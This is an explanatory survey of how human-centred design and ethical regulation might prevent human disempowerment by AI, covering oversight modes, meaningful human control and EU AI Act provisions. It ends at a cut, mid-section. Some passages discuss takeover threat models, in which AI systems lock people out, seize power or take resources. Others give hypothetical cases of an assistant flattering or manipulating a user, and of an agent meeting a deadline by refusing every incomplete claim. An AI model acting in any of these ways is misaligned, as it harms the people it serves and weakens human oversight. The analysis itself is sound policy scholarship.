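# Human-centred AI design and ethical regulation as safeguards against human disempowerment

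## What disempowerment means and how design and regulation are meant to prevent it

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), human disempowerment means people losing the ability to direct their own lives or, collectively, their society. The concern arises because AI systems now draft, rank, recommend and decide in matters that people used to settle themselves, from replying to a partner to assessing a claim for welfare benefits.

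Human-centred AI design and ethical regulation are two commonly proposed remedies. Human-centred design aims to extend human abilities and keep people in control instead of replacing them. Ethical regulation covers laws, and related codes and voluntary commitments, that aim to make AI respect autonomy, dignity and rights. Design changes the product, while regulation puts duties on the organisations that build and use it, though a law can also require a design feature such as a stop button.

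Writers on AI use "disempowerment" to mean at least three different things, and whether human-centred design or regulation works depends on which of them it has to prevent.

### Three meanings of disempowerment

The narrowest meaning concerns one person in one situation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic (the company that makes the AI assistant Claude) and two other institutions, call it situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that:

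- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgements do not reflect their own values;
- their actions, or actions that someone takes on their behalf, do not match those values.

Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a local building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince the resident that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, which distorts a belief. It might nudge the resident, without their noticing, towards the view that economic need outweighs nature, which distorts a value judgement. Or the resident might see the facts clearly and care about the forest, but run short of time and ask the assistant to write a public comment. If the comment fails to express what they think, only their action is distorted.

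Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, rather than passing preferences, and they hold that each person has to discover these for themselves. An assistant that replaces a user's moral judgement with its own therefore risks disempowering that user, however well-intentioned its design.

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of humanity's collective influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden seizure of power. In a town, for example, the largest employer, a factory, might replace its staff with AI systems over ten years, while a language model writes the local news and software drafts the council's budget. Nobody would have deceived the residents or taken away their votes, but a strike would no longer stop the factory, complaints about the news would reach no editor, and councillors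 would rarely depart from the draft budget. Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment in 2025. According to Sharma and colleagues' summary, they argue that people lose influence over social systems as they become less central to running them.

In its most dramatic sense, disempowerment means takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize power. On a smaller scale, this is like the owners of a family business giving a manager the passwords, bank accounts and keys, and the manager then locking them out.

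People can be disempowered on a large scale without being situationally disempowered. A resident of the imagined town may understand exactly what is happening, judge it by their own values and vote accordingly, and still change nothing. That person is not situationally disempowered, because the definition leaves aside whether the world ends up as the person would like. Sharma and colleagues do suggest how the situational kind could lead to the large-scale kind. They expect that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI systems. If such teams win work because they are more efficient, and the people in them have let the output stop reflecting their own values, then economically and culturally important work will drift away from human values. This is a conjecture, and their study of individual chat transcripts cannot test it.

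### What a takeover would take away

Much writing on takeover tries to show that AI systems might gain enormous power and then assumes that people would lose theirs. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a philosophical paper from the University of Oxford, examines that second step. He grants for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and that their goals will not include respect for human flourishing. He then asks what follows for people. (He sets aside two other routes to the loss of collective control: a group of humans who use AI to seize power over everyone else, and a world that AI has made too complex for anyone to understand or steer.)

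Whether people are disempowered when AI gains power depends on which sense of "power" is meant. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, while power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. When one party holds illegitimate power over another, the other party is disempowered by definition. But one party can gain power-to without another losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer, for example, may grow rich and influential while patients gain years of life. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns power-to, since money and technology help with almost any goal. Inferring directly from this that people must lose whatever AI gains therefore confuses the two senses.

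Bales also separates three losses that the word "disempowerment" can cover:

- **Domination**: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Legitimacy matters here, because a basketball coach who decides the team's training and positions, with the players' consent and for their good, has power over them without disempowering them.
- **Incapacitation**: people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, for instance to find food and shelter or form social ties.
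- **Disenfranchisement**: humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

People can suffer one without the others. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep control of most of the Earth and live well there while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would have no say in the overall course of civilisation. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment.

Two better arguments link AI power to human loss, and each needs extra premises. The first is that AI systems might control people to use their labour or stop them interfering. The systems would have to be strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their work or be vulnerable to their resistance, a middle range that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Force would also have to serve the systems better than trade, which is far from obvious, since nations often gain more by trading than by fighting.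 The second is that AI systems might take the resources that people need, which they could do without being in the Goldilocks zone.

Both arguments become much stronger if some systems have what he calls broadly-scoped goals. A stock-trading system that has to give advice on one trade within the next minute needs few resources, but a system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, can always use more.

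Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment of humanity is relatively strong if one accepts the assumptions of its best-known proponents, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. He considers the matter unsettled but guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. Even this fairly relaxed view therefore depends on remedies of some kind working.

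### Why a lost skill or a borrowed judgement may be harmless

Disempowerment has to mean something narrower than any change AI makes in what people do or know, or the word would be useless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill or the failure to acquire it because a machine does the work. The traveller still knows where they are and still goes where they want, so on this definition of disempowerment they have lost no power over their life. Deskilling becomes disempowering when a person needed the lost skill to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on it.

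Children defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose to place themselves under another's authority. Such deference disempowers people only if it leads them to hold false beliefs, adopt values that are not their own, or act against their own values. A doctor, for example, controls access to prescription drugs and shapes how patients understand their health, which creates what Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment potential. Whether a patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor does what the patient considers to be in their best interest. Medicine addresses this risk through ethical training and a principle of patient autonomy, while still relying on the doctor's expertise. Advocates of ethical regulation want similar safeguards for AI.

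Potential disempowerment is also easier to measure than actual disempowerment, because a chat transcript rarely shows a user's deeper values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly counted conversations with the potential to disempower, and found severe potential in fewer than one in a thousand.

By this definition, anyone with a false belief is situationally disempowered to some degree, with or without AI, so the useful measure is whether an interaction moves a person in that direction. The definition is also slow to register dependence because it concerns outcomes rather than capacities. A driver who has forgotten how to read a map does not count as disempowered until the navigation signal fails somewhere that matters. That may be acceptable for a driver, but it probably is not for a radiologist who can no longer read a scan unaided. In the radiologist's case, it makes sense to track the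 skill itself as well as the outcomes.

### How human-centred AI entered policy and design research

The phrase "human-centred AI" came into common use within about two years, in policy and design research at nearly the same time. In April 2018 the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), published an AI strategy that put people at the centre of AI development and called this "human-centric AI". In June it set up an independent High-Level Expert Group to draft ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment, as Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group released a draft of the guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

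The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) calls for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and sets out seven requirements to that end. The first is human agency and oversight, followed by safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The Commission's policy paper *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) endorses these requirements and adds that AI applications should enhance people's abilities rather than replace them.

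The guidelines were not legally binding. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a staff member on the expert group, supported their aims but insisted in *Laying down the law on AI* that a voluntary framework could only be a first step. Some binding law already existed. The European Commission pointed to the EU's data protection regulation, which lets people demand human intervention in certain fully automated decisions and contest the result. The EU's AI Act later made human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems.

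Other governments acted within weeks. On 22 May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy states, adopted its *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which it describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its 36 members and six other countries signed up, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In June the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation. One of the OECD's five principles was originally called "human-centred values and fairness". The OECD now lists it under "human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy", which shifts the emphasis from a design philosophy towards rights that a person could claim.

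The usual reference point in design research is *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020). Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued that designers can combine high levels of both human control and automation, and that well-designed products of this kind improve human performance. He accepted that some situations call for full human control and others for full computer control, but warned against an excess of either. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) credits Shneiderman's paper and his own 2019 work with the first systematic frameworks for human-centred AI. Xu wants people to keep final authority over decisions even when an AI system acts as a collaborator. He also reports a worry, which he traces to Shneiderman, that treating the system as a teammate could lead designers to give human control away.

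### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. The expert group named three modes of oversight, and the European Commission defined them in its policy paper. A welfare office that uses software to assess claims can illustrate each mode.

| Mode | Definition | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system | A caseworker checks each proposed refusal before it takes effect |
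| Human on the loop | People can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitor it in operation | Staff test the software before launch, then watch its refusal rates and investigate odd patterns |
| Human in command | People oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it | Managers decide which claims the software may handle, how much discretion caseworkers keep, and whether to use it at all |

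The European Commission noted that intervening in every decision is in many cases neither possible nor desirable, and it asked for more testing and stricter governance wherever people can exercise less oversight. It did not treat the table as a ranking from the most control to the least. Outside the EU texts, "on the loop" often just means that a supervisor steps in when necessary.

The modes address different kinds of disempowerment. A caseworker in the loop might protect one claimant from one wrong refusal. Only the definition of human in command mentions effects on the economy and society and the option of not using the system, so it comes closest to addressing a gradual loss of collective influence. In every mode, though, an official or an operator holds the control. The claimant benefits only if that person uses it well, or if the law gives the claimant a way to object.

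### The causal claim and its critics

The case for both remedies depends on a causal chain. A design feature or legal duty changes how an organisation builds or uses an AI system. That change keeps a person, or a public acting through its institutions, able to make a decision, which lets them avoid a harm. In the welfare office, the law requires a caseworker to review each refusal, the caseworker has the time, information and authority to overrule the software, and a family that the software wrongly flagged keeps its benefits. The chain breaks if the office ignores the duty, if the caseworker approves whatever the software recommends, or if the harm arises where no caseworker can intervene. Each link needs its own evidence, because offices may ignore a well-drafted law, and an office that obeys it may still turn away the wrong families.

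Some critics doubt that a human reviewer adds much, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Another concern is that users may like an assistant that flatters them or decides for them, and may reject a design that makes them think. Other critics expect companies and public bodies to comply only on paper.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment implies that humanity as a whole could lose its influence even if every individual safeguard worked as intended. Advocates of slowing or halting AI development doubt that design and rules can keep pace with more capable systems, and want to limit the systems themselves. Supporters of lighter regulation argue instead that heavy obligations delay useful products and burden small firms, often to prevent harms that existing law already covers or that may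 never occur.

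## The case for human-centred design

Advocates of human-centred design hold that people lose control over AI systems largely because of design choices. Ben Shneiderman has argued this for decades. In a 1997 public debate with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, he argued for software that users can understand and direct, while she argued for software agents that act on a user's interests without being asked. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Shneiderman (2021) blamed designs that start from machine autonomy for stock market flash crashes, fatal self-driving car accidents and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

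The airliner illustrates what Shneiderman means by a design choice. One of its automatic flight systems depended on a single sensor. In his account, the designers believed that this system could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual, and pilots received no training in how to override it. People could have made each of these decisions differently.

*The road to a human-centred digital society* (De Cremer, Narayanan and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument from engineers to companies. It argues that people must keep responsibility for what they call a machine's decision, because people put in place the rules and settings within which it happens. It also argues that most investment in automation aims to cut costs, and that this shapes the products. Call centres, for example, reward staff for fast, mechanical work and then complain that they lack empathy, and start-ups now sell software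 that coaches staff to sound empathetic. A human-centred approach would start by changing what staff are rewarded for.

A list of accidents cannot show that more human control would have prevented them, since people also crash cars and aircraft without automation. The argument is also mostly about people's control over their own work and lives, and is less useful for judging whether a society keeps its collective influence.

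### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Engineers long treated human control and automation as a trade-off. On a widely cited ten-level scale from 1978, each step towards automation takes some control away from the person. At the bottom the person does everything, in the middle the computer carries out a suggestion if the person approves, and at the top the computer acts alone and ignores the person.

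Shneiderman's main idea is to replace the single scale with a grid, in which a designer chooses the levels of automation and human control separately.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle: the rider steers and balances, and often enjoys the skill | Phone camera: software sets focus and exposure, while the user sees the picture in advance and can move the focus point |
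| **Low human control** | Clock: it does one simple thing without intervention | Airbag: it inflates before anyone could react |

Some tasks call for mostly automation or mostly human control, rather than high levels of both. An airbag has to deploy without waiting for a person's approval, and a pianist wants to play the music personally. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a review of the field, describes over-automation and over-control as separate risks. Shneiderman's examples of sensible limits on human control include ignition locks that stop drunk drivers from starting a car, and a lock that prevents pilots from reversing a jet engine's thrust until the aircraft is on the ground.

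His most useful example is a device that gives morphine to hospital patients, which he imagines in four versions. The first is a simple drip that delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. The second is more automated and chooses doses based on the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors, but it cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. The third lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more, then blocks further doses for six to ten minutes to prevent an overdose. The fourth keeps the trigger but also uses sensors and machine learning to choose a safe dose, explains to the patient why limits matter, and reports to a control centre that monitors hundreds of pumps. In this last version automation and control complement each other, because the patient supplies information the machine lacks and the machine guards against the patient's mistakes.

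The grid is harder to apply to decisions about people. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and automation. A lift passenger chooses the floor but not the speed, and whether that counts as high control depends on which choices the passenger cares about. In a welfare office, software might give the caseworker an override button but give the claimant no control. The same software would then sit in the top right of the grid for the caseworker and the bottom right for the claimant.

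### Teams, organisations and outside oversight

Good interfaces are only part of the proposal. In an article for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Shneiderman sorts 15 recommendations into three layers:

- **Team practice**: engineers keep activity logs modelled on aircraft flight recorders, test the software on data from each setting where people will use it, check it for bias and build interfaces that explain its output.
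- **Organisational safety culture**: managers hire and train for safety, report failures and near misses, and hold regular reviews.
- **Outside oversight**: governments, auditors, insurers, campaign groups and professional bodies check the work from outside.

Suppose the morphine pump gives very small patients slightly too high a dose. The log records each dose, a hospital review board notices the pattern while reviewing near misses, and an insurer declines to cover the pump until the manufacturer fixes it. The board would have little to examine without the log, and might be the only one to read it.

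Shneiderman reports doubts about this scheme. Engineering teams may feel they lack the resources for these practices, competition may make a company's commitment to safety modest and short-lived, and industry insiders may dominate the professional bodies that write standards. He suggests annual safety reports with standard measures and independent oversight, and accepts that organisations may take years to mature. De Cremer and colleagues are more pessimistic. They doubt that ethical frameworks without enforcement will do much, and compare technology companies with banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators also left firms largely to regulate themselves. So even some advocates of human-centred design think it needs pressure from outside the company.

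### Intervening without switching the system off

Control requires some way to act when a system goes wrong. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that a stop button is too crude for most purposes. Some trucks have an assistant that brakes automatically to prevent collisions. When a car joins the motorway just ahead, the assistant may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it on again. A better control would suspend the assistant for a set time, then switch it back on and notify the driver.

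An intervention here is a temporary change to what an automated system does. Intervenability means that the system has an interface designed for such changes. The interface lets users see selected parts of the process, shows them what they can change, and lets them start, end or undo the change quickly. Reconfiguration alters the system permanently. Herrmann illustrates the difference with an office coffee machine. Turning a knob to get more water in one cup is an intervention, because the next person still gets the usual coffee. If nearly everyone turns the knob, someone should change the default, which is a reconfiguration.

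He distinguishes six levels of intervention, ordered by how much planning they demand. In a benefits office they might work as follows:

1. A clerk rejects the software's decision on a claim and lets it try again once a missing document arrives.
2. She changes the decision herself.
3. She corrects an income figure or relaxes a rule for this claim and runs the software again.
4. She raises a threshold to see whether the software would still have flagged the claim.
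5. She changes how the software will treat a type of future claim, for instance by holding all refusals from a flooded district for a month.
6. She changes the handling of several linked claims, such as one family's housing and child benefits, while watching for side effects.

The fourth level is a way to learn about the system. Herrmann describes a plant operator who receives a warning that a pump is about to fail. She keeps a spare ready but ignores the warning to find out how reliable such predictions are. Interventions can also reveal faults that require reconfiguring the system. If clerks keep clearing people with dual citizenship whom the software has flagged for fraud, the office should change the software. Herrmann wants people to make the final decision on any such change.

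He derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan actions, without studying users, so the ordering is a reasonable guess. The idea itself also has a problem. Interventions are supposed to be rare, because a system that needs constant correction saves no work, but a person who seldom needs to step in may stop looking for the unusual cases that require it.

### Explanations, prompts and ways to object

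To intervene well, a user needs to know what went wrong. If the software flagged a claim because it misread a payslip, the clerk can correct the figure. If it flagged the claim because a rule marks all cash income as suspicious, someone has to reconsider the rule instead. When the only explanation is "high risk", the clerk cannot tell which has happened.

Shneiderman prefers interfaces that make explanations less necessary. A mortgage applicant who could vary the loan and the repayment period on screen, and see how the likely decision changed, would have less need for a letter explaining a refusal. This works best when applicants can change the factors that affect the decision, and offers little to someone the software rejected because of where they live.

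Some designers want to go further and make users think before they receive an answer. *Pro-human AI design*, a blog primer from December 2025, gives the example of someone who has to write a long document at work. People often discover while drafting that they were answering the wrong question, and a tool that produces the text at once takes away that opportunity. The primer suggests a tool that asks the user a few strategic questions before helping. It does not test the idea, but researchers have tried similar prompts in experiments, and users do not always welcome them.

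Developers of chat assistants now publish rules on how their models should treat user autonomy. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) says that the assistant should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and that it may let users rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may just want the code, but if they have said they want to learn programming, the assistant should help them learn. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the assistant should neither flatter users nor steer them to serve an agenda of its own. Publishing these rules lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developer intended, but the rules do not guarantee that the model will follow them, and the developer can rewrite them.

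All of this helps the person using the system. A welfare claimant usually isn't that person, and needs a way to contest the decision. Shneiderman links explanation to redress, since people who understand a decision can challenge it if they think it unfair or wrong. For an appeal to work, the claimant must know about the decision and the reasons for it, and be able to submit evidence. Someone with the authority to reverse the decision must then review that evidence afresh, which is easier if the office has kept a record of what the software did. But an appeal usually comes after the harm has begun, and a family may be unable to wait months for its rent money.

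Participation brings affected people in earlier. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) treats a workplace system as never finished and in need of continual redesign with its users and others it affects. In a benefits office, claimants could point out before launch that seasonal workers have irregular payslips, and clerks could report which flags they keep overruling. People can also participate by applying pressure from outside. Shneiderman credits the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, with getting large companies to reduce gender and racial bias in their facial recognition products within two years. That group had a public platform, whereas claimants have much less influence in a consultation that managers are free to ignore.

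### Leaving people with real work

Human-centred design also covers which tasks people keep. Herrmann draws on older research into job design to argue against automating everything that software can do and leaving people only marginal tasks, such as clicking "approve" or entering data that the machine cannot read. A well-designed job includes preparing, planning, carrying out and checking a piece of work, and it lets the worker see that the result matters to someone. It also uses a range of skills and gives the worker room to decide how to use the software's output.

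For the clerk, this could mean handling some claims from the first interview to the final decision, while the software does calculations and searches for missing documents. She would then know what an ordinary claim looks like, which should help her recognise a strange one. But she would often process fewer claims per hour than if she only clicked approve buttons. Herrmann accepts that managers need persuading that the extra organisational effort is worth it.

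### Meaningful human control

These mechanisms give people ways to act, but they do not settle when a person is really in control. The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners wanted people to remain responsible for the use of lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define the phrase precisely. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but may have too little information to judge whether to press it, or may not understand what the system can do. They propose two conditions that a system must meet.

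The first is **tracking**. The system has to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false. Similarly, the system's behaviour would have to change to match if the relevant reasons or facts were different.

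An image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies performed well, but it did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky standing in snow as a wolf. Benefits software could fail in the same way if most fraudulent claims in its training data arrived late at night. The software might catch many frauds by checking when claims were submitted, but also flag an honest nurse who fills in her form after a late shift. Its accuracy figures could look good even if it didn't serve the purpose of fraud detection.

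The second condition, **tracing**, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands the system and can fairly bear moral responsibility for the result. That person need not be the one at the controls. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, a manager who bought software without checking it may be responsible for a bad automated decision. Users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

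Together the conditions rule out many cases, including the husky classifier and the button-presser, but a person can still lose control of their own life to a system that other people control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a system track the relevant reasons of some human beings, who may be its designers, managers or legislators, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. Software that accurately carried out a minister's harsh benefits policy might meet both conditions while claimants had no say.

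The conditions have also proved difficult to engineer. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes them as high-level requirements that still lack general properties a developer could build towards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds both conditions demanding for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. It adds that a system can track someone's immediate reasons perfectly but fail to track their more distant ones. For example, an agent told to clear an office's backlog of claims by Friday might do so by refusing everyone with an incomplete form.

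### A clerk with fifteen seconds

A hypothetical case shows how much an office must do to put these ideas into practice. A clerk has one hour to review 240 benefit applications, which software has ranked by how likely they are to be ineligible. She has 15 seconds for each application, enough to see the score and perhaps the name and press "confirm", yet the office can claim that a person reviews every decision.

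The office then redesigns the work so that only 48 applications, a fifth of the total, need her review. She now has 75 seconds for each, five times as long as before. This is an improvement, but time alone does not let her decide anything. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists incomplete information, short deadlines and the way a system presents its output among the things that weaken human operators. The redesign has eased only the deadlines. The clerk also needs to see the evidence behind a score in a form she can read in about a minute. She needs the authority to overrule the software without asking a supervisor, and her performance targets must not penalise her for doing so. She also has to be able to set aside files that will take twenty minutes and ask applicants for missing documents.

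The software's decisions on the other 192 applications now take effect without anyone looking at them, and the risk depends on how the software picked the 48. Suppose it gets 24 of the 240 decisions wrong. If it is good at identifying its doubtful cases, the clerk might receive 16 of the mistakes and 8 would go through unseen. If it picks no better than chance, she would receive about 5 and about 19 would go through. She can't tell which is happening from her 48 files alone.

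The office could add a random sample of 12 unreviewed applications, which would give her 60 files to check at 60 seconds each. With 8 mistakes among the 192 unreviewed applications, the sample would contain none on more than half of all days, so one clean sample would prove very little. Over 20 working days, however, she would see 240 of these files and could expect about 10 mistakes among them, enough to show that something was wrong.

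The harm from unseen mistakes also depends on what the software is allowed to do on its own. If it can approve claims but never refuse them, its unseen mistakes will mostly cost the office money, though a family that has to repay a benefit months later can suffer badly. If it can refuse claims, some of its unseen mistakes will harm eligible people immediately, and their only protection will be the right to appeal.

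Tracing leads to a similar conclusion. If the clerk confirms a wrong refusal after 15 seconds, it would be unfair to hold her chiefly responsible, because the responsibility traces back to whoever gave her an hour for 240 applications.

### The objection that all AI is human-centred

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, doubts that "human-centred AI" has a specific meaning. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2026) defines AI as a relationship between technology and people in which an artefact appears to do human cognitive work. Under this definition, an abacus counts as AI, as a neural network does, because it takes over some mental arithmetic. So does the alarm clock, which replaced the knocker-upper, a person paid to wake people by tapping on their windows. Every such case involves human thinking, so AI is always human-centred, and the label gives a buyer or a regulator no information.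 Guest also thinks that hiding the human part of AI distorts how people understand it and makes criticism harder.

If Guest is right, a company could call the clerk's original job human-centred because it involved a human. But she considers technology beneficial when it enhances human cognitive work, neutral when it replaces that work, and harmful when it displaces it. Her objection is therefore more to the label "human-centred" than to the aim behind it.

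Advocates can reply by stating criteria that a product could fail. One is that operators should know that an automatic system exists and how to override it, which the 737 MAX failed. Another is that a reviewer should have time to read the evidence, which the clerk's 15-second reviews fail. An office could test for tracking by checking whether the decision on a claim changes when one relevant fact is changed, such as a recent job loss, and stays the same when an irrelevant one is changed, such as the time of submission. It could also count how often clerks overrule the software and how often appeals succeed. None of these tests captures everything people mean by human-centred, but each excludes some products.

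Espinal Maya (2026) attempts a more formal definition in *From Automation to Augmentation*. He agrees that the concept, as writers on industry use it, is "operationally vacuous", and uses an economic model to define it. In the model, AI multiplies workers' productivity by φ(D, W), where D is the amount of AI a firm has and W describes the workplace along five dimensions: the interface, who has authority to decide, how people and machines divide tasks, how both learn from feedback, and the psychological conditions of work. A workplace counts as human-centred if ∂φ/∂W is positive for each dimension, meaning that a small improvement in any one of them, with the others held fixed, would raise the multiplier. He also proposes a 36-item questionnaire that firms could use to score themselves.

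This definition excludes some workplaces, but it may not exclude the right ones. Espinal Maya says explicitly that it is economic, not moral, so a change that gave workers more say but reduced output would count against a firm. It also leaves out people outside the firm, such as the claimant. The evidence is also early, because he has not yet tried the questionnaire in the field, and the survey of 6,799 Colombian manufacturers he uses shows only that better-managed firms also tend to innovate more. Only 14 of the 120 papers he reviewed dealt with who has authority to decide, which is the dimension he considers most important of the five and the one that matters most to the clerk.

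His model also suggests that firms weighing only their own profits will invest less in human-centred design than would be best for everyone, even where it is profitable. A firm that trains its staff to work well with AI loses part of the benefit when they leave for a competitor or when rivals copy what it has learned. Bad working conditions also damage people's health, and others bear part of the cost. He therefore concludes that workplace redesign needs coordinated investment, including in education and governance.

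## The case for ethical regulation

Espinal Maya's model gives an economic reason to expect firms to neglect human-centred design even where it would be profitable. Supporters of regulation start from the simpler observation that the people an AI system harms often did not choose it.

An employer that buys software to rank job applications will judge it mainly by how much time it saves recruiters. Applicants cannot choose the software and may never learn that the employer uses it. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that people are often unaware of AI systems that affect their rights. The committee heard about software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It also heard about profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic prisoners, who cannot choose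 a different system.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose two firms sell ranking software, and one makes a product that requires a recruiter to spend two minutes reviewing every rejection. With 570 rejections, that adds 19 hours of work. The other firm's product sends the rejections automatically. An employer comparing costs will probably buy the second product, so the careful firm has to drop the feature or lose the sale. If the law requires a review whichever product the employer buys, the careful firm no longer loses sales by including it.

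*Human Experience and AI Regulation* (Bryson, 2023) makes a similar argument about product law, which requires companies to follow their industry's good practice. A company that develops a safer method can publish it and so oblige its competitors to improve, which removes the fear of a "race to the bottom". Bryson thinks that voluntary principles have proved inadequate. She cites miscarriages of justice that involved automated decisions, including the British Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software. However, the Post Office was already subject to binding law, so the case is better evidence of the need for a practical way to challenge a computer's output than of the failure of voluntary principles.

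The UK committee also found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. For example, an employer usually can't inspect the data behind a ranking model. The committee called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its evidence shows gaps in existing law but cannot show that a new law would close them.

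The European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics, which also advises the Commission, published a joint statement on 16 November 2026. The statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, argues that traditional guard rails are no longer enough, partly because AI is developing so quickly and societies are becoming dependent on it. The advisers would let lower-risk uses proceed faster, but want stronger testing and human oversight for systems that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They also want Europe to build its own capacity to evaluate AI, without which regulators would have to rely on companies' accounts of their own products.

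Rules also need an authority strong enough to enforce them. According to Bryson, Microsoft and Google threatened to withdraw services from the EU over its data protection law, but stayed to keep access to 450 million relatively wealthy people and have at least approximately complied. She thinks obligations become unenforceable when companies grow too powerful, so she treats competition law as part of AI regulation.

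### Bans on manipulation and exploitation

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them professionally. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems and requires certain other systems to be transparent.

The bans in Article 5 come closest to addressing situational disempowerment. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban on manipulation applies when an AI system meets all of these conditions:

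- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- someone therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also applies only when a system materially distorts behaviour and significant harm is involved, but it does not require deception. A lending app that detects that people have fallen behind on their rent and offers them ruinous loans when their accounts are empty might breach this ban even if all the information it gave them was true.

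The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets both bans as aiming to preserve people's ability to make autonomous decisions. But the bans cover much less than Sharma and colleagues' definition of situational disempowerment. For example, a chat assistant might flatter a user into sending a letter that he later feels was not really his own. The assistant's developer may not have intended to manipulate anyone, and the harm may be too small to count as significant. A regulator would also have to show that the user would otherwise have decided differently. This may be easier for a group, for instance if a company's own tests of two screen designs show that one changes thousands of customers' choices.

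Article 5 also bans some forms of social scoring, as well as systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans limit what an institution can do with its knowledge of a person. They have applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that each case needs its own assessment and that the European Commission's guidelines are not binding. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes two more bans that apply from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

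### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems. These are systems used in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring or welfare, or as a safety component of a regulated product.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a recruiter might use a model built to rank candidates for one kind of job to fill another.

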